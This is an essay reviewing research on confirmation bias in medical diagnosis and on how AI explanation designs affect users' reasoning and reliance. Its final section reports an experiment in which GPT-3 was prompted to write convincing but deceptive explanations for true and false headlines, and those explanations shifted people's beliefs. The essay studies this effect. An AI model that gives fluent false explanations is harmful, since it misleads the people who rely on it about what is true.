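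Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, told doctors how to reason instead of letting them choose. They asked nine kidney specialists and six residents to diagnose ten cases each. The doctors read a few lines about each patient and committed to a first diagnosis. They then received the rest of the case, with one of two sets of instructions assigned at random. For half of the cases, they listed several diagnoses and noted which findings fitted each one, which did not, and which should have been present but were missing. For the other half, they drew a decision tree and applied it.

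The decision tree raised the residents' odds of success more than fivefold, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.6 to 20, because there were only six residents. The specialists did no better with the tree, and they didn't draw one in 70 per cent of the cases where they should have. The results therefore support Coderre and colleagues' ranking of strategies for the residents but not for the specialists.

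These doctors often revised their early diagnoses. Their first diagnoses were right 35 per cent of the time and their final ones about 67 per cent, and nearly all the changes went from wrong to right. Bass and colleagues attribute the improvement to the analysis, but the doctors also had much more information by then, and no group received that information without instructions. The doctors corrected only about half of their wrong first diagnoses, though each case contained enough information to solve it. Bass and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may have been one reason.

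### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

Jenny Rudolph's operating-room study shows what doctors do with a diagnosis once they have one. In the scenario, described in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008), a trainee anaesthetist takes over the care of a 29-year-old woman, played by a computer-controlled mannequin, who urgently needs her appendix out. Soon the oxygen in her blood starts to fall. The cause could be asthma, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant, but some of the evidence contradicts each of these. The actual cause is mucus partly blocking her breathing tube, and treating anything else won't help for long.

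Rudolph followed what 39 trainees said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, went over the video with them afterwards and sorted them into four groups:

| Group | Trainees | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered (mean) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Vagabonds | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
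| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The steps in the last column come from standard procedures that combine treatment with testing, so each one helps the doctor judge whether the diagnosis is right. The fixated trainees quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis, returned to it ten times on average and often repeated the same step. The vagabonds had many ideas but moved on before testing any of them properly.

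Miller describes the successful trainees as jumping to a conclusion and then looking for evidence against it. The figures support the second part of that description better than the first. The fixated group settled quickly, while the adaptive trainees considered almost as many diagnoses as the vagabonds. The adaptive trainees differed by taking a diagnosis through enough steps to rule it out or act on it. Both the fixated and the adaptive trainees started from hypotheses, so that cannot explain why only the adaptive group succeeded.

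Rudolph sorted the trainees after watching them, which makes it harder to separate cause from effect. A trainee who happened to think of the blocked tube had good reason to carry on with the steps, because they were working. Two of the nine "adaptive" trainees did not solve the problem, so the label doesn't simply mean "successful", but the evidence is still limited to seven successes in one emergency.

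Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model to see what could produce the groups. The simulated doctor has three wrong diagnoses to work through before the right one, and the main setting is how much her growing confidence in a diagnosis reduces her attention to new evidence. If the reduction is large, she never leaves the first diagnosis. If it is very small, she drops the three wrong diagnoses quickly but then drops the right one too, because the results that would confirm it arrive too slowly. She settles on the right diagnosis if the reduction is moderate or if she tests faster.

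A later version, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, concludes that confirmation bias can be helpful. The model was meant to reproduce the behavior of Rudolph's groups, so it can offer a possible mechanism but no new evidence about doctors. "Bias" also seems the wrong word for the helpful behavior, because a doctor who keeps a diagnosis until the test results come back and then gives them full weight hasn't discounted any evidence.

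### What doctors look for after a first diagnosis

A wrong final diagnosis is not enough to show confirmation bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates confirmation bias from anchoring by how doctors search for and weigh evidence. One experiment, described in *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*, recorded how psychiatrists searched. The researchers led them to diagnose depression in a patient who had Alzheimer's disease, then offered 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each diagnosis, and asked which ones they wanted to know more about.

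| Search | Share of psychiatrists | Reached the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for the first diagnosis | 13% | 30% |
| Balanced | 44% | 53% |
| Mostly against the first diagnosis | 43% | 73% |

Psychiatrists who looked for evidence supporting depression did worst, as the theory predicts, but only about one in eight of all the psychiatrists searched that way. Nearly half of those who did a balanced search still got the diagnosis wrong. Since the psychiatrists chose what to look at, some who looked for evidence against depression may already have suspected Alzheimer's.

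In three online experiments with physicians, *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* found that doctors who were very certain at the start asked for less information, evaluated it in a more biased way and changed their diagnosis less often. Asking for less can be reasonable if the certainty is justified, but biased evaluation is harder to defend. The researchers had hoped that showing doctors a list of possible diagnoses early on would counteract overconfidence, but it made no significant difference. There was some sign that doctors took the list as confirmation when it included the most likely diagnosis. This is a problem for any interface that relies on users considering the few alternatives it adds.

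Direct evidence of this kind is scarce. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care before hospital, found only two studies that reported on confirmation bias. Attempts to steer doctors can also fail. In another simulated anaesthetic emergency, *The impact of the framing effect on performance* found that changing how a colleague framed the handover did not change how long doctors took to reach the correct diagnosis. Only a third of the doctors resolved the case.

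### Training doctors to resist bias

Medical schools have tried teaching doctors about these biases, and reviewers disagree about whether it works. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the research mixed but says it tends to show a benefit across various outcomes. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* concludes that many current methods do surprisingly little or nothing to improve diagnostic accuracy or reduce medical errors. Both could be right if training changes what doctors know about bias more than it changes their diagnoses.

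*10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites one of the more encouraging results, an experiment in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a comparison group. But the researchers had written the five test cases around common biases, so the trained students knew what kind of errors to expect, an advantage that a doctor on a ward doesn't have. In nursing, researchers have mostly described bias without trying to reduce it. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports that only five of 77 studies tested an intervention.

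Researchers also disagree about what training should fix. Rudolph (2003), in *Into the big muddy and out again*, blames failures in the operating room on how doctors reflect, communicate and monitor their own thinking, rather than on gaps in technical knowledge. Norman (2024) argues nearly the opposite, that diagnostic errors come from not having the right knowledge available, and that both slow, analytical thinking and fast thinking produce them. Rudolph's trainees had all learned about blocked tubes, which supports her view, but doctors who have learned about a problem may not think of it while a patient's oxygen is falling. In 2005, Norman recommended deliberate practice with many examples, which would give doctors better initial diagnoses instead of teaching them to distrust the ones they have.

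## The intensive-care diagnosis tool of 2019, designed from theories of reasoning

Doctors usually learn the known remedies for bias through lessons about the pitfalls of their own thinking. Danding Wang, Qian Yang, Ashraf Abdul and Brian Lim proposed building the same remedies into an AI system's explanations, as a "crutch" for doctors checking their reasoning. Their 2019 paper links theories of reasoning to kinds of explanation, then applies the result to a diagnostic tool that 14 clinicians tried out.

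The researchers who built the tool were dissatisfied with how designers chose explanations. Some designers used whatever technique was popular, and others worked from lists of what users had asked for in surveys. Neither approach gives much reason to expect that an explanation will help someone make a better decision.

### From a theory to a display

The framework has four modules:

1. The module on how people should reason collects Peirce's three inferences, the hypothetico-deductive method and theories of causal explanation. It also includes expected utility theory, which ranks choices by how good their possible outcomes are and how likely.
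2. The module on how people actually reason covers fast and slow thinking, the biases, and forward and backward reasoning. Slow thinking can fail too, for instance when a doctor reasons carefully from a badly calibrated test.
3. The module on how AI generates explanations covers probabilities, similar cases, feature attributions, rules and the charts that display them. It also lists questions that a user might ask of a system, such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how certain".
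4. The last module matches explanations to the errors they might reduce.

Arrows connect the modules, and the team's handout, *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, describes how a designer uses them in three steps. First, the designer learns what users are trying to work out and which biases they are prone to, by reading, watching them at work or designing with them. Second, the designer follows the arrows to explanations that serve those goals or counter those biases. Third, the designer combines the explanations in one interface.

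Some paths start from a user's goal. In an example from *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the user wants to know what caused a surprising output. People usually explain an event by contrasting it with what they expected, so the path leads to a "why not" explanation (why the system did not predict pneumonia) and then to a counterfactual one. The path for confirmation bias starts from the hypothetico-deductive method. Fast thinking interferes with this method and produces the bias. Base rates or feature attributions counteract the bias, and the designer can show the attributions as a sorted bar chart.

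Wang and colleagues drew these arrows by looking for logical connections in the literature, and they admit that such a framework is hard to validate. Each arrow from a bias to a display is therefore only a hypothesis about how the display will affect users. Most of the arrows also began as advice to doctors, and advice that works when a doctor follows it deliberately may not work when software carries it out for her.

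### Four biases and their remedies

The advice comes from *Understanding Decision Making in Critical Care* by Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet (2015), an overview for intensive-care doctors. Psychologists have named more than 50 such mental shortcuts. Wang and colleagues kept four that an AI explanation seemed able to help with, and turned each piece of advice into a display.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Advice to doctors | Proposed display |
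|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The patient resembles cases of one disease, and the doctor does not ask whether another fits better | Compare the patient with typical cases, and be suspicious when none matches well | Typical patients for each diagnosis, with their similarities to this patient and differences |
| Availability | Memorable diagnoses seem more common than they are | Look up the base rate | How often each diagnosis occurs in the data |
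| Anchoring | The doctor fixes on an early value or diagnosis | Use tests to "prove" other leading diagnoses; imagine the diagnosis was wrong and work out why | Feature attributions for several diagnoses; counterfactual rules; "what if" changes to the inputs |
| Confirmation | The doctor collects redundant support for a hypothesis instead of evidence for its rivals | Use the hypothetico-deductive method; try to disprove the diagnosis; consider more common conditions | Findings before predicted diagnoses; base rates |

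The interface follows the theory most closely for availability bias, where the doctor should look up a number and the screen supplies it. The match is looser for anchoring. A doctor who imagines that her diagnosis of shock was wrong might recall that the patient takes blood pressure tablets, which is information the model may not have. The tool instead gives her a counterfactual rule, that the model would not have predicted shock if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Since the pressure was 80, the rule shows her the model's threshold but gives her no new reason to doubt the diagnosis. Changing an input to see whether the prediction survives has the same limitation, because it tests the model's stability rather than the diagnosis.

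The framework's fifth strategy, for users who trust the system too much, is to show them the inputs, the output and how certain the model is, so they can tell when to be wary. Wang and colleagues therefore want doctors to see the model's confidence, but not before anything else.

### The tool

The team trained its model on MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records, because clinicians could not reason sensibly about invented patients whose vital signs might not fit any disease. They used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The model estimated the risk of a range of conditions, which could occur together, from a patient's first 24 hours of vital signs. The inputs were 17 vital signs, each summarized by 7 statistics in 7 time windows, which makes 833 features.

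SHAP, the method behind the tool's feature attributions, splits a prediction into a baseline and a score for each feature:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_{833}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for this patient, $\phi_0$ is its average output over a reference set of patients, and every other $\phi$ is the amount by which one feature pushed the output up or down. Because 833 scores are too many to read, the tool grouped most of its explanations by vital sign. That makes the screen readable, but adding up the scores can hide evidence from a doctor looking for reasons to doubt the prediction. If a patient's blood pressure was low in the morning and recovered by evening, the early readings may push the prediction towards shock and the later ones away from it. The total for blood pressure could then be close to zero.

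The team used a method called LORE to produce the counterfactual rules. It generates artificial patients similar to the real one, records what the model predicts for each and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree's branches show which changes would alter the prediction. The team also included sensitivity analysis, which tests whether a prediction holds when the inputs change slightly.

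In the paper's screenshot, the vital signs over time are at the top left and the predicted risks of disease at the top right. The attributions are below the risks, and the rules run along the bottom. The findings and the predictions are visible together, so clinicians could start with the findings but did not have to.

### Findings first

Designers usually recommend the opposite order, showing the prediction and the system's confidence first and the details on request, mainly to avoid overwhelming the user. Wang and colleagues argue that showing the prediction first encourages backward reasoning. A doctor who first reads "shock, 85 per cent" will look at the vital signs with shock in mind. If she reads the vital signs first, she can draw up her own list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) and treat the prediction as a second opinion.

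Wang and colleagues recommend showing findings before the predicted diagnoses, but their findings include both patient data and feature attributions. Patient data, such as a blood pressure of 80, are neutral. An attribution is a score towards a particular output, so a long bar pointing towards shock reveals the prediction almost as clearly as the percentage does. Following their reasoning, a designer should probably hold back the attributions as well, or show them for several diagnoses at once without indicating which one the model ranks highest.

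Starting from the findings may also have a drawback, as it did for the students reading ECGs in Norman and Brooks's experiments. Numbers and charts are harder to overlook than the features of an ECG, but a doctor facing 17 vital signs over 24 hours may miss a pattern the model would have shown her, and she may have little time to search for it.

### Base rates

The other remedy for confirmation bias is to show how common each diagnosis is before the doctor looks at the patient's findings. In the earlier example, one in five patients had shock, and low blood pressure, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raised the probability to 43 per cent. If only one in 50 had shock, the same finding would raise it to about 6 per cent. A doctor who doesn't know the base rate cannot tell which of these probabilities applies to her patient.

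A base rate also makes the model's confidence more informative. Suppose the screen gives shock a probability of 85 per cent, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. If the base rate is 20 per cent, the findings have multiplied the odds by about 23, and something in the chart counts strongly for shock. With a base rate of 80 per cent, they have multiplied the odds by only 1.4, and the model is mostly reporting that shock is common on this ward. (Both calculations assume that the model's probabilities are accurate.)

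It is less obvious why showing the base rate should reduce confirmation bias in particular. As Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet intended, a doctor who favours a rare diagnosis will see that it is rare and may think of more common ones. But if she favours a common diagnosis, the base rate gives her one more reason to stick with it. The base rate corrects the odds she starts from, but it doesn't show whether low oxygen distinguishes shock from other diagnoses, so she can still misread every later finding.

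Wang and colleagues suggest taking the number from either the frequency of the diagnosis in the training data or the SHAP baseline, which they treat as equivalent. The two can differ for models like theirs, because SHAP scores for boosted trees are usually in log-odds, and an average of log-odds does not convert back into an average probability. If a model gives one patient a 50 per cent risk and another 1 per cent, the average risk is about 25 per cent, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 9 per cent. It would be safer to count how many patients in the training data have the diagnosis.

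### The same method as cause and cure

The hypothetico-deductive method is thus both the start of the path to confirmation bias and, in the table of remedies, the cure for it. These roles are consistent if the bias comes from skipping the method's last step, the attempt at refutation. The paper's wording supports this reading, since the biased doctor it describes looks for confirming evidence, and the recommended remedy is for her to try to disprove the diagnosis.

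People can spend a long time testing a hypothesis and still leave out refutation. In the think-aloud study *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, confirmation bias went with prolonged and narrowly focused evaluation of a hypothesis.

The reading does not explain why showing findings first should help. That order changes what the doctor sees before she has a hypothesis, but the missing step comes at the end of her reasoning. She could read every vital sign, reason soundly forward to a diagnosis of shock and then dismiss the normal lactate. Wang and colleagues also justify the order on the grounds that users who see the prediction first do not consider other hypotheses independently. This is a good reason, but it concerns which hypotheses the doctor considers, a problem their own table lists under anchoring.

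The display that seems most useful for refutation, feature attributions for several diagnoses, is in the anchoring row. It could show a doctor that low oxygen pushes the model towards a clot in the lung as much as towards shock, so low oxygen gives her little reason to prefer either diagnosis. If the problem is failing to attempt refutation, this display belongs in the confirmation row, and showing findings first belongs in the anchoring row.

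The evidence that Wang and colleagues cite for the link between backward reasoning and confirmation bias is also weaker than it looks. It comes from *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (Crowley, Legowski and colleagues, 2012), in which pathologists diagnosed slides of skin disease on a computer, marking findings and possible diagnoses as they went. The software recorded confirmation bias whenever someone entered a wrong diagnosis and then added findings that supported it, but not when someone did the same with a correct diagnosis. Because this definition only includes cases with an error, the count cannot show that people who start from a diagnosis make more errors than people who start from findings.

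Crowley and colleagues also found few significant differences between levels of training across the eight biases they studied. If backward reasoning caused confirmation bias and novices reasoned backward more often, one would expect the least experienced pathologists to show more confirmation bias.

### What the clinicians did

Wang and colleagues recruited 14 clinicians, aged 24 to 29, from the internal medicine department of a local hospital. Most were residents, and on average they had 2.9 years of working experience, including about two months in intensive care. Each met at least two researchers for about 30 minutes, learned to use the screen and then diagnosed one or two real cases while thinking aloud. They could use as much of the tool as they liked, although the researchers sometimes prompted them to try a feature. The team called these co-design sessions because they aimed to find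 out how clinicians would use the explanations and what they would want changed.

Most participants deliberately avoided the AI's diagnosis at first, and many avoided its explanations too. One participant, P13, began with the vital signs and their attributions because he wanted "an idea of [his] own differentials first instead of being influenced by system prediction". Once participants had their own diagnosis, they wanted to know what the AI's was. If it gave a disease a higher risk than they expected, they looked for the vital signs that might be responsible and judged whether those readings were believable. They similarly checked the attributions and rules for anything that surprised them.

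P3 was the exception. On his second case he started with the predicted diagnoses, then looked at the attributions, and got the case wrong. Wang and colleagues present this as flawed backward reasoning. But he had already seen the system be accurate on his first case, so he may simply have come to trust it, which would be automation bias. It is hard to say what kind of mistake he made, because the paper does not report what he thought before he looked or whether the AI was wrong about the second case. He was also only one person.

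Most of the other participants did not start from the AI's diagnosis. This is a problem for the theory, because they had little experience and novices supposedly reason backward. Perhaps doctors nearly three years into practice are no longer novices in the relevant sense. A doctor can also reason backward before looking at the AI's prediction, for example by glancing at a chart, thinking of shock and checking whether the other vital signs match.

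Wang and colleagues give a simpler explanation: the participants did not yet trust the tool and knew that depending on it could bias them. This should worry a designer who relies on users to choose the right order, because P3 changed his order after one accurate prediction, and a doctor who has used a reliable system for a year will have seen hundreds.

Some of the clinicians' requests went beyond the framework. P4, P7 and P14 wanted to see earlier patients with similar symptoms and vital signs, whatever their eventual diagnosis. This would allow a comparison that is impossible when a system retrieves only patients with the predicted disease. They did not want the system to rank these patients by a single similarity score, because they distrusted how it would calculate the score.

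P6 thought it contradictory that systolic and diastolic blood pressure had opposite attributions for a heart attack, and participants generally preferred to see related vital signs together. Many also wanted the notes, the physical examination and the ECG, even though the model used none of them. P7 said she could not diagnose from vital signs without the patient's context. Her complaint also applies to showing findings first, because a system may not be able to show the finding that would refute the diagnosis.

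The clinicians wanted base rates for patients in the same age group or with the same symptoms as the one in front of them. Wang and colleagues recommend providing these, and describe the request as Bayesian reasoning. These rates are useful, but they make it easy to count a finding twice. Suppose a doctor sees that 43 per cent of patients with low blood pressure have shock, starts from that figure and then counts the low blood pressure as evidence. She will multiply the odds by 3 again and arrive at 69 per cent. A screen that filters the base rate should therefore show which findings the rate already reflects.

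Wang and colleagues conclude that participants moved back and forth between forward and backward reasoning to generate and confirm hypotheses, following the hypothetico-deductive method. They do not report how often participants looked for evidence against a favoured diagnosis, which would distinguish this method from confirmation bias. They also had no comparison group, such as clinicians using a screen that showed predictions first, and did not measure bias or diagnostic accuracy. The sessions show that young doctors will use such a tool and that most like to think first, but they provide no evidence that the displays reduce confirmation bias. Wang and colleagues present the exercise as only a first step in evaluating the framework.

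The publisher issued a corrigendum to Wang and colleagues' paper on 16 September 2019, four months after the conference. The copy on the research group's website dates from January 2019, so its details may differ from the corrected version.

### Later tests

Several later studies are relevant to the recommendations, though none compared doctors who saw findings first with doctors who saw predictions first. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians rated an AI's treatment advice as more useful when it came with a feature explanation than when it came as text alone, and said the explanation made them more confident. A version that compared alternative treatments, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' remedy for anchoring, scored slightly but not significantly lower. These ratings measure usefulness and confidence, not bias, and a doctor who becomes more confident may also become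 more biased. One participant also assumed that the advice depended on a measurement that was not in the feature chart.

Clinicians may not welcome explanations that rule out other diagnoses. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts gave such explanations low scores, even though participants often reasoned this way in the explanations they wrote themselves. Participants also wanted to know how reliable the AI's predictions were, but the study did not provide this information.

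*Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) describes a system that meets the request for source data. It diagnoses heart murmurs and draws its explanation over the sound recording. Each possible diagnosis implies a murmur of a certain shape, and the diagram shows that shape against the patient's heartbeat. A doctor can therefore check the proposed diagnosis against the recording, which she could not do with a bar chart of attributions.

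An experiment by Ha and Kim (2024), reported in *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, comes closest to testing the base-rate remedy. They combined four debiasing strategies with three types of explanation, gave each participant one combination and measured trust and confirmation bias. Giving people "a priori information" reduced the bias. This is encouraging, but they measured confirmation bias towards the AI system, which may differ from a doctor's bias towards her own diagnosis. Information given in advance can also include much more than base rates.

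The most detailed evidence on base rates comes from people with little medical knowledge. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. All participants first read that people typically catch more than one cold a year, that many have influenza more than once in their lives and that Europe had seen only six locally acquired cases of dengue. For each patient, participants saw ten symptoms that did not point clearly to one disease, chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

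Everyone worked with two AI models, 60 patients for each. The researchers had trained the balanced model on equal numbers of the three diseases. For the unbalanced one, they removed 95 per cent of the colds and influenza cases, so about 90 per cent of what remained was dengue. They then picked patients so that each model was right exactly half the time. Multiplying out the odds ratios in their analysis gives the number of dengue answers for every answer of "cold":

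| AI model | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Unbalanced | 0.70 | 1.10 |

With the unbalanced model, dengue overtook the common cold. Participants also chose dengue more often as the session went on, even before they saw the advice for a new patient, so they seem to have picked up the model's tendency to predict it. They still under-relied on the model's advice. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 12 per cent of the time on average, compared with 55 per cent for the balanced model.

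Von Felten and colleagues see little base-rate neglect for dengue before the advice, because participants chose it less often than a cold. This seems to understate the neglect. Someone who has just read about six cases in all of Europe, and who sees symptoms that fit all three diseases, should almost never answer "dengue", but participants chose it about two-thirds as often as a cold. They also chose influenza about as often as a cold. Describing base rates once, in words, evidently did not get people to use them fully. We cannot tell from the study whether the descriptions helped at all, because everyone read the same ones. Participants may also have suspected that a test of three diseases would include plenty of each, which was true for the balanced model.

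The researchers suggest icon arrays instead. These are grids of small figures with the affected people coloured in, and they have reduced base-rate neglect in earlier medical studies. The researchers also concede that anchoring on the AI's advice could explain part of their result.

The numbers in such a display have to come from the right population. If the designers of the dengue tool had followed Wang and colleagues' advice and taken base rates from the training data, people in Europe would have seen dengue listed as 90 per cent of cases with the unbalanced model and 33 per cent with the balanced one. Both figures are absurd. Hospital records are less distorted, but MIMIC-III comes from a single hospital in Boston, and a doctor elsewhere needs to know how common shock is on her own ward.

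## Inductive, abductive and deductive explanations compared

Wang and colleagues used theories of reasoning to decide which information a doctor should see. A designer can also present the explanation as an inference for the user to complete. Each of Peirce's three types of inference involves a rule, a case and a result, and the reasoner works out one from the other two. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) built explanations on this pattern and compared how people responded to them.

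Suppose a neural network reads a scrawled digit that could be a 4 or a 9, and answers 9. The designer could explain this answer in three ways:

- An inductive explanation shows three other handwritten digits that the network treats as similar, all of them 9s. The user has to work out what they have in common with this one.
- An abductive explanation lays a heat map over the digit, with red marking the areas that counted most towards 9. The user has to work out which part of the shape accounts for the answer.
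- A deductive explanation gives the features and the rule in a sentence, such as "a closed loop on a straight stem makes a 9" (an invented example). The user only has to decide whether to trust it.

The word "abductive" fits the heat map only loosely. Someone reasoning abductively about the digit would ask whether a writer who meant a 9 would be more likely to leave these marks than one who meant a 4. The heat map shows what influenced the network and leaves out the 4. The heart-murmur system described earlier, which checks a diagnosis against the recording, is closer to abduction.

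### Digits and reviews

Cau and colleagues ran two online experiments, one with 659 people reading handwritten digits and one with 665 people judging whether Yelp reviews were good, average or bad. Each person classified a single item, shown together with the AI's prediction and an inductive, abductive or deductive explanation, or no explanation. For the reviews, the inductive explanation was three similar reviews. The abductive and deductive explanations both came from LIME, a feature-attribution method. One shaded the important words in the review, and the other listed the ten most important words for each sentiment with their weights. These two explanations therefore differed more in how they displayed the same kind of information than in their form of inference.

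The AI was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. The researchers also varied its uncertainty, which they measured by running the network many times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers changed. Participants did not see this measure. Half of the items were hard for people, based on how 30 others had done on them beforehand.

The table gives the odds of agreeing with the AI, relative to having no explanation. I converted these from the paper's regression coefficients. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

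| Item and state of the AI | Inductive | Abductive | Deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, AI certain | 3.8* | 0.3* | 1.0 |
| Digits, AI uncertain | 3.7* | 5.3* | 1.4 |
| Reviews, AI certain | 1.1 | 0.4* | 1.0 |
| Reviews, AI uncertain | 2.8* | 5.1* | 2.7* |

If half of the people given no explanation agreed with the AI, odds 3.8 times as high would mean that 79 per cent agreed. Cau and colleagues call inductive explanations the most persuasive, which is true on average, but abductive explanations had a larger effect when the AI was uncertain, and similar reviews made almost no difference when it was certain.

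The clearest evidence that examples mislead people comes from digits that the AI got wrong with high certainty. For these digits, people's odds of answering correctly were about one eighth as high when the explanation showed similar digits as when there was no explanation. The evidence from reviews is less direct. People agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, but the main analysis did not test whether this depended on the kind of explanation.

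Cau and colleagues note that the similar examples belong to the class the AI predicted. This is probably why they persuade people. If the network misreads a 4 as a 9, the user sees three 9s, just as she would if it had read a real 9 correctly. The 9s are therefore no evidence that the answer is right, although she might become suspicious if they look unlike her digit. Batista and Griffiths's confirming chatbot chose its examples in a similarly one-sided way.

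More strangely, abductive explanations made people disagree with the AI when it was certain and agree when it was uncertain. Cau and colleagues say this needs more research. Participants could hardly have been responding to the uncertainty itself, because they recognized only about 22 per cent of uncertain cases as uncertain.

The choice of items may explain it. Each kind of explanation had its own digits and reviews, and its figure in each row of the table is based on only four items, two of which the AI got wrong. If one of the digits with a heat map was an obvious 7 that the AI called a 2, nearly everyone would have disagreed with the AI, whatever the explanation. People with no explanation saw items drawn from all three sets, so comparing them with the heat-map group does not remove the problem. The result for similar digits has the same weakness, since the finding about predictions that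 were certain but wrong depends on two images.

Other experiments do not settle which form is most persuasive. Cau and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues on decisions about nutrition. When the AI was wrong, people in that study were right more often with examples than with rules, which suggests that examples are not always the more misleading form.

Cau and colleagues suggest using these effects deliberately. A designer could measure the model's accuracy when it is certain and when it is not, then choose explanations that make users more likely to agree with the model where it is usually right and less likely where it is often wrong. This might improve decisions on average, but it would not help a user notice an individual error, such as a 4 that the model has labelled as a 9.

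### Loan decisions and people who enjoy thinking

Two of the researchers, Federico Maria Cau and Lucio Davide Spano, later tested a wider range of explanations using loan applications. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each accepted or rejected eight applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. Some had no help from AI. Others saw an AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy, either alone or with one of four types of explanation: similar applications, feature attributions, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals.

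The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They expected people with a high need for cognition to benefit more from the explanations, but these people were no more accurate than the others and found the task no easier. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decision, then the explanation, then the information about the AI.

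This study does not reproduce the persuasive effect of examples, since showing similar applications had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance on the AI or reported effort. However, Cau and Spano cite an earlier stock-trading experiment in which examples led to more over-reliance than the other forms when the AI was confident but wrong, so the effect is not unique to handwritten digits.

One possible reason is that the loan system chose the three nearest applications without requiring them to have the same prediction as the current one. A user could see neighbours the AI would have rejected beside an application it would accept. The two experiments also differed in many other ways. A row of digits is much easier to compare than a table of loan applications with eleven attributes each. The loan participants had practice and could see the AI's confidence, and high confidence multiplied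 the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4.

Users saw the AI's prediction for each similar application, without the correct decision. They could check whether the AI treated similar applicants consistently, but not whether it treated them correctly. Including the correct decisions would have made these applications more useful.

Counterfactuals gave the most promising result, though only in an exploratory analysis. The paper emphasizes that they increased reliance on correct predictions, but its accuracy figures suggest that they helped mainly when the AI was wrong. In those cases the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high, while there was almost no change when the AI was right. People could only accept or reject, so being right when the AI was wrong meant disagreeing with it. Direct comparisons between the kinds of explanation found no reliable differences in overall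 accuracy, so this result needs repeating.

People also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions. If the result holds, the type of explanation that most helped people reject mistakes was also one of the harder ones to understand. A designer who chose explanations by asking users which was clearest might have dropped it.

### False explanations of news headlines

A language model can explain its answer with a fluent argument, whether or not the answer is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested such arguments on 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI and could then change the rating. Some saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others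 saw the label followed by an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

The researchers had GPT-3, an older language model, write the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…". The completions were arguments about the headline and did not show how the AI had reached its label. Because the researchers then selected the best ones, the experiment shows what a careful deceiver could do but doesn't measure how often a chatbot misleads people by accident.

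These are the average ratings after feedback, calculated from the paper's regression:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A deceptive label alone removed most of the difference in belief between true and false headlines. Adding an explanation led people to believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. Most of the effect still came from the label, as the explanation changed average belief by only about a quarter of a point in each case. When the researchers repeated the experiment with trivia statements, deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the label.

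Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as with fake news. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that if it were true, the label would have to be true as well. Suppose an AI calls a true headline about a government report false. "No such report exists" would be a valid argument for that label, even though it is untrue. "The government has published inaccurate reports before" would be invalid, because this report could still exist and be accurate. (Both examples are invented.)

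Invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines by about 0.2 points less than valid ones did. They made no significant difference when the AI tried to discredit true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could help protect them. It might help with invalid arguments, but someone trained only in logic would have no reason to reject the valid ones, which were more convincing for false headlines. To catch those, a reader has to check whether the report exists.

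The main weakness of explaining by rule is that deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and the user often cannot check them from the screen. A loan officer can see that an applicant meets every condition of an if-then rule and still not know whether the rule is a good one. Cau and Spano's interface gave the rule's precision, the share of matching cases in which the AI makes the same prediction. But precision measures how well the rule describes the AI, which may be wrong.

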